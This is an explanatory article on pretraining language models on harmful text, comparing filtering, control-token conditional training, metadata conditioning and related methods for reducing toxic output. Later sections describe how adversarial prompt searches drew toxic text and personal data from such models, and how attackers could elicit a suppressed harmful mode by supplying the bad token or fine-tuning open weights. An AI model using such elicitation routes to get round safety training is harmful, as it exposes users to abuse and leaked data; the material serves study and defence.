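# Training Language Models on Harmful Text Without Teaching Them to Produce It

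## Why train a model on text it should not write?

A language model learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Much of this writing comes from the web, which includes insults, threats, hate speech and instructions for causing harm. Developers have usually filtered out such material by deleting the offending documents before training begins. A smaller line of research leaves the material in and changes how the model learns from it, in the hope that the model will understand harmful text but not write it.

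An assistant that helps moderate a discussion forum might read each comment, flag the abusive ones and explain the decision to whoever posted them. It must recognise an insult in any phrasing without ever writing one. The usual way of training a language model makes it hard to meet both requirements.

### How learning a text becomes the ability to write it

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really did come next. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. For a document $x$ of $n$ tokens it adds up to

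$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, call this objective, maximum likelihood, the dominant approach to training language models.

Suppose a training document contains the comment "You are an idiot", followed by the moderator's note "Removed for personal attack". If the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.01 after "You are an", the loss on that token is about 4.6. At a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7, so training shifts the weights to make "idiot" more likely there. The model draws from these same probabilities when it writes, so getting better at predicting insults also makes it better at writing them. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate)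 High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training objective as entangling the two abilities.

Training on the moderator's note instead teaches the model to recognize harmful text. To predict "personal attack" rather than "spam", the model has to detect that the preceding comment insulted somebody. It learns to do this by predicting harmless words with harmful ones in its context. Ordinary training teaches the model both to recognize harmful text and to produce it, because every token counts equally in the loss.

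### Training stages and harm classifiers

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the text of a huge and varied corpus, often of trillions of tokens according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Fine-tuning comes later and uses a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as forum comments paired with verdicts. It is part of post-training, which covers whatever turns a pretrained model into a usable product. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a workable one: an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and usually longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics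 with general text.

Developers can't read trillions of tokens, so they label harmful text with classifiers, which are smaller models that score a passage for some property. The older studies relied on Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw trained it on forum comments that human annotators had judged, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score is the estimated probability that a comment is toxic, so a comment at 0.7 is not necessarily more toxic than one at 0.5. Developers pick a threshold and discard whatever scores above it.

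Some developers instead discard a fixed share of the text. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages and a rule that removes the 5 percent of documents with the highest scores in each language. Such a rule removes the same share from every language, regardless of how much abuse the documents contain.

### What filtering did to models in 2021 and 2023

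Two fairly careful studies measured the downsides of filtering out harmful text. Their models are tiny and old by present standards, and the results are mainly of historical interest, but the case for keeping harmful text still relies on them.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a cleaned scrape of the web. They trained three more on versions of C4 that excluded documents scoring above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 for toxicity on Perspective. These versions kept 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents. Each model then wrote 25 continuations for each of the 100,000 sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts. Given a toxic opening, the model trained on all of C4 produced at least one toxic continuation 87 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the model trained on the most heavily filtered version. With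 harmless openings, the rate fell from 44 to 17 percent.

Filtering worked, but it weakened the model considerably. With the strictest filter, the model had roughly the same loss as an unfiltered model a third its size. Its loss rose by 7 percent on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 and by 34 percent on documents scored at 0.5 or above, as one would expect of a model that had seen very little such text. Welbl and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it reads. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.78 to 0.73, a drop they rightly call modest. The filtered model also saw less than a quarter of the corpus, so the missing toxicity may not account for all of the drop.

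More troubling, filtering also removed harmless text. The model trained on unfiltered text predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, the loss rose more for sentences about women than for those about men, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) had already found that several detoxification techniques made models worse at predicting nontoxic tweets. The likely cause is the classifier, since toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to some dialects and to any mention of certain identities. This is a practical defect for the moderation assistant, which would be least familiar with the ordinary speech of people whom forum abuse often targets.

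Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, asked a question closer to the assistant's job, namely what filtering does to recognition and to writing side by side. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of C4 and of the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources. Some selections dropped documents above a toxicity threshold. One "inverse" filter did the opposite and dropped the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned the models on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and tested how well they spotted more of it, and measured separately how often the models wrote toxic text. The C4 results, as percentage changes against the model that saw everything, were these:

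| Documents removed | Data kept | Recognising toxicity | Writing toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

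In the bottom row, toxic writing fell by half and average recognition by a twentieth, but the loss in recognition was uneven across the four test sets. On two of them, recognition dropped by less than two points. The other two were rounds of DynaHate, an adversarial collection of hard-to-classify hate speech, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Those are the cases a forum moderator most needs help with. The gap remained after every model had been fine-tuned on labelled examples, so task-specific training did not make up for what the pretraining corpus lacked.

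Longpre and colleagues allow that the models may have done worse at question answering simply because they had less training data. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports this explanation on a much smaller scale. Removing every toxic sentence from a small corpus hurt performance slightly, and so did removing an equal number of harmless sentences. The drop in recognition is harder to explain this way. When Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 for writing quality instead of toxicity, they removed more than half the data, and recognition improved by 1.8 percent.

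The small differences are less reliable because Longpre and colleagues did only one training run per selection. Their unfiltered C4 model scores 91.2 on one recognition test in the toxicity results and 93.1 on the same test in the quality results. The inverse filter's gain of 1.4 percent is close to that level of noise, though it scored best on all four tests.

Both studies also used Perspective to choose the training text and to grade the output, which makes filtering look more effective than it is. Welbl and colleagues checked this with human raters, who agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But the raters judged most of the outputs that still scored above 0.75 after the strongest interventions to be not toxic at all. Of the most filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay". Researchers will be unable to repeat these measurements after December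 31, 2026, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for how researchers measure toxicity.

### The case for keeping the text

Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining, then curb toxic writing by fine-tuning the model or steering its output. Strict filtering would also remove good writing, including novels, along with the abuse. In their survey of the data, documents with high toxicity scores were better written, on average, than documents with low ones, largely because books contain strong language and sex.

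Wang and colleagues argue for training on harmful text because of how models are used. Companies now use language models as safeguards to screen other people's text, and any deployed model will receive hostile requests whether or not its developers trained it on any. A model that has barely seen abuse is poorly prepared to respond to it well.

Training on everything and repairing the model afterwards also has a weakness. Korbak and colleagues point out that large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data, so fine-tuning has to suppress behavior the model has already learned in pretraining. They prefer to keep the undesirable text in the corpus and shape the model's behavior during pretraining.

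None of this justifies keeping every kind of harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering can give durable protection against unwanted knowledge about biological threats but not against toxicity. It suggests the reason is that toxicity is a propensity and, unlike knowledge about biological threats, doesn't depend on precise information.

### Two families of methods, and what "decoupling" can mean

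One family of methods attaches a marker to harmful text. The marker may be a control token, a special vocabulary item that labels the next sentence as good or bad, or a whole instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. The model still learns to write harmful text, but it learns to do so after the marker, which is left out when the model is used. Conditional training, the method Korbak and colleagues prefer, belongs to this family.

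The other family of methods changes the loss. The insult stays in the model's context, but training no longer rewards the model for predicting it. The model still learns to predict the moderator's note that follows, as usual. Wang and colleagues' method, SLUNG, works this way.

Researchers describe both families as "decoupling" understanding from generation, a term that covers several different claims. The simplest is a claim about abilities, that the model scores well on a test of recognising insults and seldom writes one. This can be true of the moderation assistant regardless of how it works internally.

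A stronger claim is that one direction in the model's activations tracks whether the text is abusive, while a different one governs whether the model is about to be abusive. If so, an engineer could in principle suppress the second without changing the first. Welbl and colleagues tried something related with an existing technique, PPLM, which trains a linear classifier to detect toxicity from the activations and then pushes them towards the non-toxic side as the model writes. On toxic prompts, this reduced the unfiltered model's rate of toxic continuations only from 87 percent to 76 percent. Evidently, detecting a property in the activations does not guarantee much control over it.

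Decoupling can also mean that the capacity to write abuse sits in an identifiable set of the model's weights, which a developer could remove. DExperts, a method that Wang and colleagues discuss, comes close to this by training separate "good" and "bad" models and using both to adjust the probabilities of each next token. A model can pass every behavioural test without having any such separation in its weights.

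How much this matters depends on who has the weights. When a company serves the moderation assistant through an interface, users only exchange text with it. The company can remove a marker that a user types and run a classifier on each reply before sending it. For such a model, a separation of abilities that withstands hostile prompts may be enough.

Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads the model can bypass those controls by supplying the marker for bad text or fine-tuning the model on a file of insults. Wang and colleagues object to control tokens for this reason. They argue that the model still learns to write the harmful text, and that an attacker can work out which signal prompts the model to produce it. Their own method avoids teaching the model to write that text at all, which should leave less for an attacker to elicit. They did not test this, and they leave resistance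 to such attacks for future work.

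## How does a control token separate learning harmful text from writing it?

Conditional training changes the training text but not the training procedure. A developer adds a good token and a bad token to the model's vocabulary and puts one in front of each sentence in the corpus. The model then learns to predict the tagged corpus as usual. When the model is used, it generates text that follows the good token.

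### Tagging a forum thread

Korbak and colleagues split each document into sentences and score each one with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. Sentences that score below a chosen threshold get the good token, and the rest get the bad one. In the thread with "You are an idiot" and the moderator's note, the insult would get the bad token, and the note would get the good one if the threshold were lenient enough.

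The model still learns to predict "idiot", but with the bad token just before the sentence. It also learns to predict the moderator's note after the insult, now with a good token in between.

Let a document consist of sentences $x^1, \dots, x^m$, and let $c^i$ be the token in front of sentence $x^i$. With the sign reversed to give a loss, Korbak and colleagues' objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = -\log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^m, x^m) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[ \log p_\theta(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}) + \log p_\theta(x^i \mid c^{\le i}, x^{<i}) \Big].$$

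The term on the right, inside the brackets, trains the model to predict a sentence from its label and everything before it. Over a whole corpus, this amounts to learning two distributions, $p(\text{text} \mid \text{good})$ and $p(\text{text} \mid \text{bad})$, with one set of weights. The term on the left trains the model to predict the label of the next sentence before reading it. This affects how a developer runs the model.

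By Bayes' rule, the distribution after the good token is

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{text})}{p(\text{good})}.$$

Here $p(\text{text})$ is the distribution an ordinary model learns, and $p(\text{good} \mid \text{text})$ comes from the classifier. Conditioning on the good token therefore gives the ordinary distribution, reweighted towards text the classifier accepts. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats alignment in general this way, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. Conditional training learns the conditioned distribution directly, from the first step of pretraining.

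### What classifier errors do to the labels

No classifier sorts sentences perfectly, and the model learns its mistakes along with everything else. Take 1,000 sentences, 100 of them harmful. The classifier misses 20 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the clean ones, which gives this split:

| Label | Harmful | Clean | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good token | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |
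| Bad token | 80 | 45 | 125 | 64% |
| Both together | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A model that learned both distributions exactly would write a harmful sentence 2.3 percent of the time after the good token and 64 percent of the time after the bad one. Longer training would not lower the 2.3 percent, because the 20 harmful sentences the classifier missed are labeled with the good token in the training data. A classifier that missed half as many would lower it to 1.2 percent (10 of 865). One that missed just as many but made no false alarms would lower it only to 2.2 percent (20 of 920).

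Because of false alarms, the model will tend to avoid writing anything like the 45 clean sentences mislabeled with the bad token. As with filtering, many of those sentences could be civil remarks in African-American English, although conditional training at least keeps them in the training data.

A filter that used the same classifier on the same sentences would delete the 125 flagged ones and leave the same 875, so filtering and tagging tie at 2.3 percent in this idealised example. Any advantage of tagging has to come from what the model learns from the flagged sentences, or from ways real training differs from the example.

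Without a token, the protection disappears. A model with no information about the label should produce a weighted mixture of the two distributions:

$$\frac{875}{1000} \times \frac{20}{875} + \frac{125}{1000} \times \frac{80}{125} = 0.10.$$

That is the rate in the original corpus, and so also the rate for a model with ordinary training. Even this assumes that the model has learned to treat a missing token as an unknown label. If every sentence in training carried a token, untagged text is unfamiliar, and the loss does not determine what the model writes without one. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, relies on how the model behaves when its marker is absent.

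### Earlier versions of the idea

Language models had used such labels for years before anyone applied them to harm in pretraining. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text in which every training sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia or Amazon reviews. The codes took almost no work to produce because they came with the data. They changed how the model continued the same opening, so that "A knife" led to a scream and a spider after the code for horror stories, but to a satisfied customer and a rating of 4.0 after the code for reviews.

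Keskar and colleagues also used the codes in reverse, to estimate which part of the training data a passage most resembles. The model computes how likely the passage is under each code. The same calculation would let a conditionally trained model detect harmful text. In the worked example, a sentence is seven times as likely to carry the good token as the bad one before its wording is considered. If "You are an idiot" is 50 times as probable after the bad token as after the good one, the odds that the bad label fits become 50 to 7, or an 88 percent chance.

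The abilities to recognise harmful text and to write it remain closely linked. The model can recognise the insult because it has learned to assign it a high probability after the bad token, and it would use the same probability to write the insult.

Korbak and colleagues compare conditional training to the decision transformer, a 2021 model from reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards for their actions. The model trains on records of rewards, situations and actions, including records of poor play. An operator then specifies a high reward, and the model predicts the action that would go with it. The records of poor play help the model learn how the task works, and requesting a high reward keeps it from imitating that play.

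Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, combined this idea with control codes to clean up a finished model, GPT-2 large. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. The model writes continuations for a set of prompts, and Perspective API scores them for toxicity.
2. The developer sorts all the continuations collected so far into five equal groups by score and gives each group its own token.
3. The model trains on all five groups, each under its token, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2.
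4. The model writes new continuations after the token for the least toxic group, and these join the pool.

The labels are relative to the pool, so as it fills with cleaner text, a continuation has to be cleaner to reach the top group. The best token therefore comes to mark cleaner text as training goes on. By contrast, Korbak and colleagues' threshold stays fixed throughout training.

Lu and colleagues tested the resulting model on 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 continuations each. The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 52 percent to 3.5 percent, with only a small loss of fluency. On story prompts from a different dataset, it fell from 61 percent to 1.8 percent. Perspective again provided both the training signal and the grades, but human raters also tended to find Quark's text less toxic. On the original prompts, they judged it less toxic than GPT-2's in 21 percent of comparisons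 and more toxic in 7 percent. Quark also kept training on its most toxic samples, giving them the same weight as the cleanest ones. Lu and colleagues call this unlearning, though the model can still write toxic text because it trained on such text under a separate token.

### Where to put the labels, and how strict to be

CTRL gave each training sequence one code naming its source. For harmful text, Korbak and colleagues found that labelling smaller pieces worked substantially better, so they tagged single sentences, or single lines in their experiments on computer code. This may be because labels on longer pieces are noisier. If a forum page has nineteen civil comments and one insult, a single label for the page marks either the insult as good or the civil comments as bad.

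Sentence labels have a weakness because the classifier judges each sentence without its neighbours. "I know where you live" can be a threat or part of an offer to drop off a parcel. Dangerous instructions might also consist of steps that each look harmless. Detoxify suits sentence-level labelling because it was trained mostly on short comments, but a longer unit would probably be better for harms that develop over a paragraph.

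The bad token's meaning depends on the threshold. In a forum discussion of their results, Korbak and colleagues said they had been very cautious, giving the good token to only about the safest 5 percent of sentences. The other 95 percent got the bad token, so most text under it was harmless. In the worked example, that policy would give the good token to 50 sentences. If all 50 were clean, 100 of the 950 sentences with the bad token would be harmful, or 10.5 percent, which is almost the same as in the whole corpus.

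So a strict threshold makes the good token safer and the bad token less concentrated, but it also means the deployed model imitates only a narrow slice of its training data. This could be a problem for a moderation assistant, because a sentence explaining why a comment was racist may well fall outside the safest 5 percent.

Korbak and colleagues also left a random 1 percent of sentences untagged. This had a negligible effect on harmful output and brought the model's predictions slightly closer to GPT-3's, a similarity they used as a rough measure of general ability. They suspect it helped because GPT-3's text has no tags, and a model trained only on tagged sentences would predict such text less well. They also point to Google's PaLM 2, whose developers tagged only a fraction of the pretraining data and still got good results on toxicity.

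### Predicting the label and banning it

Because Korbak and colleagues include the control tokens in the loss, their model learns to produce them as well as respond to them. After a page of insults, it might give the bad token a probability of 0.7 at the next sentence boundary, and if it produced that token, it would write more insults. To prevent this, they set the bad token's probability to zero during generation. For toxicity and personal information, they ban the good token too, so only the start of the output has a label. For code, they let the model write a good token before each new line, which matches the training text better, and delete the tokens afterwards.

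Hostile prompts create another mismatch with training. Korbak and colleagues tested such prompts by putting the good token first, then the prompt, then the model's reply. An abusive prompt would therefore follow a good token, although in training such text usually followed a bad one. An operator of the moderation assistant could run the classifier on each incoming comment, tag the abusive ones as bad and put a good token before the reply. The input would then look like the thread with the moderator's note, but the operator would have to classify everything users send.

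*How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum post that builds on Korbak and colleagues' work, proposes reading the bad token's probability before setting it to zero. A sudden rise could warn the operator that a conversation, or an attempt to break the model's restrictions, was pushing the model towards harmful text. This is a sensible use of information the model already computes. But for the moderation assistant, the warning would often be false, because the next comment in an abusive thread is likely to be abusive whatever the assistant itself would write.

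One reader of the post objected that a model unable to produce the bad token could not explain why something is bad or warn anybody about it. The reply was that this depends on the labels. A classifier for deceit should flag a lie but pass an honest report that somebody else lied. The moderation assistant needs this distinction because it has to describe an insult to the person who posted it. A classifier that flags offensive words wherever they appear would mark these descriptions with the bad token and make the assistant less likely to write them.

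A developer can also exclude the labels from the loss. The model then sees each label as context but isn't trained to predict it, so there is little need for a ban. However, the developer also loses the warning signal, because the token's probability is no longer informative.

### Making the model work without labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, excluded the labels in this way after preliminary experiments suggested that training on them slightly hurt performance. Their method, MeCo, puts each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text. Unlike Korbak and colleagues' method, it is meant to help the model make sense of a mixed corpus. MeCo also addresses the problem of the missing label.

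Gao and colleagues measured that problem. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens with a domain in front of every document, then tested it without domains. Its average over ten benchmarks was 50.3, against 55.7 for a model with standard training, and on the harder of two sets of school science questions it fell from 42.7 to 28.8. A model that has always had a label does worse than an ordinary one when the label is gone, although the mixture formula implies roughly ordinary performance.

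MeCo avoids this by using labels for the first 90 percent of training and plain text for the last 10 percent. The resulting model averaged 56.7 without labels, the same as a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens. Mixing the same proportions of labelled and plain text throughout training gave 56.4. Gao and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the difference between the two schedules may well be noise. The drop to 50.3 is much too large for that.

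The labels still worked after the plain-text phase. When Gao and colleagues prompted the model with Wikipedia's domain, the toxicity of its output, as measured by Detoxify, was several times lower than that of a standard model with no label. On a common-sense test with no examples in the prompt, the model scored 60.9 when the questions followed the domain of a trivia site and 53.6 when they followed the domain of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

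Replacing each domain with a random string left the average benchmark score unchanged at 56.7, so the label's wording evidently contributes little to the gain from training. The label helps by marking which documents belong together. A control token likewise starts with no meaning and acquires one from the sentences that follow it, including those the classifier mislabeled.

Ending training on unlabeled text lets the model work properly without a label, but its unlabeled output will then resemble whatever that final phase contains. If a tenth of the sentences in that phase are harmful, roughly a tenth of the model's default output will be too. A developer could filter only the final phase, which is a tenth of the corpus, and leave the labeled text as it is. Gao and colleagues did not try labels for harm, and it is an open question how firmly a short clean phase would override what the model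 learned earlier.

### The model can still write the bad text

The loss supports Wang and colleagues' objection to control tokens, because it rewards the model for predicting insults after the bad token just as an ordinary loss rewards it for predicting them anywhere. When a reader asked whether they had tried the bad token, Korbak and colleagues answered that their models tended to produce toxic text after it, but not always.

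Compared with ordinary training, conditional training makes the model's default output safer without adding harmful text to the training data, but it also makes harmful output easier to elicit. In the worked example, an ordinary model writes a harmful sentence 10 percent of the time, while a conditionally trained model given the bad token does so 64 percent of the time. The strict threshold that Korbak and colleagues used would make the token much less useful to an attacker.

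A company can block the most direct way to get harmful text by stripping the bad token from users' messages. Users can still try to provoke the same text with ordinary words, and Korbak and colleagues found that all of their methods left weaknesses that a persistent attacker could exploit with prompts alone.

For models with public weights, one reader in the forum discussion of Korbak and colleagues' work suggested deleting the bad token from the vocabulary and the model before release, so that an attacker would have to rediscover it. A reply proposed going further and blocking the corresponding direction in the model's activations. In a model built like CTRL, deleting the token would remove only 1,280 of 1.63 billion parameters and leave in place the weights that turn those numbers into abusive text. An attacker with a few hundred insults could probably train replacements for those numbers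 without changing the rest of the model. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that steers models efficiently by tuning short prefixes in this way. Blocking a direction would be a more thorough defence if a single direction carried the whole difference between the two modes, but the reply cited no experiment.

In the discussion under *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a reply to a similar worry suggested training a second model to imitate the first with its harmful mode permanently off, and releasing only the second. That would remove the switch, because the released model would never have trained on text from the harmful mode. But it would have learned from much the same text as a model trained on filtered data, so it might recognise abuse no better than that model would.

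The best defence of conditional training is that it requires the model to learn the distribution of harmful text. Korbak and colleagues argue that the method separates what a model represents from what it generates, because the model must build representations of all the text to predict it, while the good token restricts the output. Their evidence is that the model does about as well as an ordinary one when fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of general language tests that covers sentiment and logical entailment. GLUE does not test whether a model can tell a veiled insult from a joke, so the result supports the claim for language in general but leaves it unproven for the harmful text that the tags are meant to preserve.

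## How much does tagging harmful text during pretraining reduce harmful output?

In the original experiment on conditional training, Korbak and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 small, a very small model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens each, roughly the ideal amount of text for that size. Conditional training cut the average toxicity of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on Detoxify's scale of 0 to 1.

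The experiments tested three preferences, each with its own automatic scorer. For the first two, the models trained on 1.95 million documents from the Pile. Detoxify scored the text for toxicity, and Scrubadub looked for personal data such as names, email addresses and social security numbers. For the third, the models trained on 1.5 million Python files, and a style checker counted violations of PEP8, Python's style guide. The code test shows whether the method also works for a preference that has little to do with harm.

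### Six ways to train the same model

For each preference, Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives. The last two columns give average scores after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of general language tests.

| Training objective | Treatment of text with a bad score | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The model learns it like any other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
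| Conditional training | The model learns it after the bad token | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | The developer drops documents with a bad average score | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood loss | The loss penalises the model for making its tokens probable | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less in the loss | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | It counts for less if it scores worse than the model expected | 66.0 | 72.7 |

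A network with no pretraining scored 53.4 on the same tests, so reward weighting for toxicity removed most of the benefit of pretraining. The differences between the top three toxicity models are about as large as the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs.

Korbak and colleagues measured harmful output by having each model write 4,096 short texts with no prompt, except that the conditionally trained models were given the good token. If Detoxify's scores were accurate probabilities, about 58 of the ordinary model's texts would have been toxic, compared with four or five of the conditionally trained model's. Filtering came second on toxicity and personal data and first on code style. Unlikelihood loss greatly reduced toxicity but did little for personal data or code style, and the reward-weighted methods barely helped on any of the three.

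The good token did little harm to general ability, except in coding. The conditionally trained models were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, although their output was somewhat less varied. On a test of writing working programs, most of the alternatives did clearly worse than ordinary training, and only filtering caught up when each model had a hundred attempts per problem.

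The comparison with filtering is uneven. Filtering kept or removed whole documents based on their average score, so a long, civil forum thread could pass with "You are an idiot" still in it, while conditional training labelled that sentence on its own. Filtering at the threshold Korbak and colleagues set for the good token would also leave almost nothing to train on, but a developer can tag text that strictly and still use the whole corpus. This is probably a large part of the method's practical advantage.

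### How the models held up under attack

Unprompted text is an easy test, so Korbak and colleagues also searched for prompts that would provoke bad output. They gave InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, four of the more successful prompts and asked it to write more like them. Each of ten rounds added 20 prompts to the pool. They scored each prompt by how bad the target model's responses were, on average, over 512 attempts.

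On toxicity and personal data, the conditionally trained model's average score after ten rounds was up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. The prompts that most effectively drew out toxicity were strings of abuse. The worst of these drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the conditionally trained one and 0.008 from the one trained with unlikelihood loss. Unlikelihood loss was by far the most robust method here, but the model trained with it was poor at predicting the last word of a passage.

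The conditionally trained model has a weakness with personal data that doesn't show up in the averages. The worst prompt the search found for it was a list of five email addresses, and the model's responses contained 0.058 items of personal data per character, or about one every 17 characters. The worst prompt found for the ordinary model scored only 0.036. A good token at the start evidently does little to stop a model from continuing a list whose next item is obvious. Scores for all the methods were still rising after the tenth round, so a longer search would probably have found worse prompts.

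### Tagging throughout or only at the end

To test the usual practice of correcting a model after pretraining, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50 or 90 percent of their training and switched them to each of the alternative objectives for the rest. On personal data, conditional training throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better). The best score was 0.0018 from switching halfway and 0.0023 from switching for the last tenth. Models that switched late were also easier to attack. One that switched to conditional training late was as bad after one round of the prompt search as the model trained that way throughout was after ten.

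A model that sees tags only in the last tenth of training also sees a tenth as many, so the experiment doesn't show whether tags work better because they come early or because there are more of them. Korbak and colleagues attribute the improvement to the quantity of feedback. The result is also harder to interpret because adding new tokens to a partly trained model's vocabulary disrupted it for about the next 100 million training tokens, a third of the shorter run.

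### When one classifier both labels and grades

Korbak and colleagues used the same scorer to label each model's training data and to grade its output, a weakness their results share with the filtering studies. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, the good token cut the share of harmful sentences from 10 to 2.3 percent, a fall of about three quarters. The share flagged by the classifier would fall from 12.5 percent to zero, because a perfectly trained model given the good token would write only the kinds of sentence that the classifier passes. Korbak and colleagues' thirteenfold reduction could be overstated in the same way, and without a second scorer there is no way to tell by how much.

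Welbl and colleagues avoided the problem in one of their tests by screening a model's output with a separate classifier and using Perspective only for grading. Gao and colleagues also avoided it in their experiment with web domains, because they used Detoxify only to grade the output. The drop in toxicity after the Wikipedia label is therefore good evidence that labels in pretraining can steer a model even when the same classifier isn't used for both labeling and grading.

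As a control, they also put Wikipedia's address in front of the output of a standard model, which had never trained with such labels. This made its text less toxic too, but by a smaller amount. Some of a marker's effect may therefore come from its ordinary meaning and require no special training. This could not explain Korbak and colleagues' result, because their good token was a new symbol with no prior meaning, but it matters for labels in plain English.

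### Labels in plain English, and what developers have used

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA tested such labels on models up to ten times larger. They divided their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective. They usually added a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before samples scoring 0.5 or above, and one such as "This is a non-toxic post" before samples scoring below 0.1. They left about 65 percent of the samples unlabelled. A second version used the score, such as "toxicity: 0.1", instead of a sentence.

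They trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters and tested them on RealToxicityPrompts. Using written labels to ask for non-toxic text cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 by 61 percent on average. Replacing samples that had toxicity scores of 0.5 or above with clean ones cut it by 17 percent, but this lenient filter removed only 4 percent of the data. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter came close to the reduction from written labels, but only by discarding most of its corpus.

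Almost all of the improvement depended on using the label. When Prabhumoye and colleagues left out the request for non-toxic text, the reduction was about 54 percentage points smaller, which would make these models worse than the filtered ones. The mixture formula predicts roughly this result. A developer using this method therefore has to include the label in every conversation.

In the main comparison, the ordinary model was not asked for non-toxic text, so some of the 61 percent reduction may come from the request itself. Perspective was also used both to label the training text and to score the output. Prabhumoye and colleagues defend this by citing an earlier finding that its scores correlate with human ratings at 0.97. That is reassuring about ordinary text, but a model trained on Perspective's labels may learn to write toxic text that Perspective misses.

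Unlike Korbak and colleagues, they also directly tested whether the models could recognise harmful text. Given 32 worked examples, the models judged whether posts were offensive, lewd or intentionally insulting, and whether they targeted a group or an individual. The models trained with written labels did 1.3 percent better than ordinary ones. The gain is small, but it suggests that a model trained this way to moderate a forum would still be able to recognise abuse, an ability it might lose under strict filtering.

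Commercial products provide much less evidence. Korbak and colleagues mention the control tokens in Google's PaLM 2 in a single sentence with no figures.

### Turning the tag into an alarm

A later project used a tag differently and combined it with several other changes to the data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM on web text, code and mathematics. Their framework has four components:

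1. Classifiers score the web text from 0, for safe, to 5.
2. Another language model rewrites unsafe passages to explain the harm. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
3. The most harmful passages become dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and articles that teach the moral reasons for refusing.
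4. A special token, the harmfulness tag, marks unsafe text.

The tag is the only component that works on harmful text in its original form. Maini and colleagues insert it at random at about 5 percent of the positions in an unsafe passage. They never put it in safe text, which has no tag of its own. The model learns to predict the tag along with the text, so the probability it gives the tag at any position reflects how likely the passage is to be unsafe. A tag probability of about 0.05 corresponds to a 100 percent chance that the passage is unsafe, and 0.04 corresponds to about an 80 percent chance.

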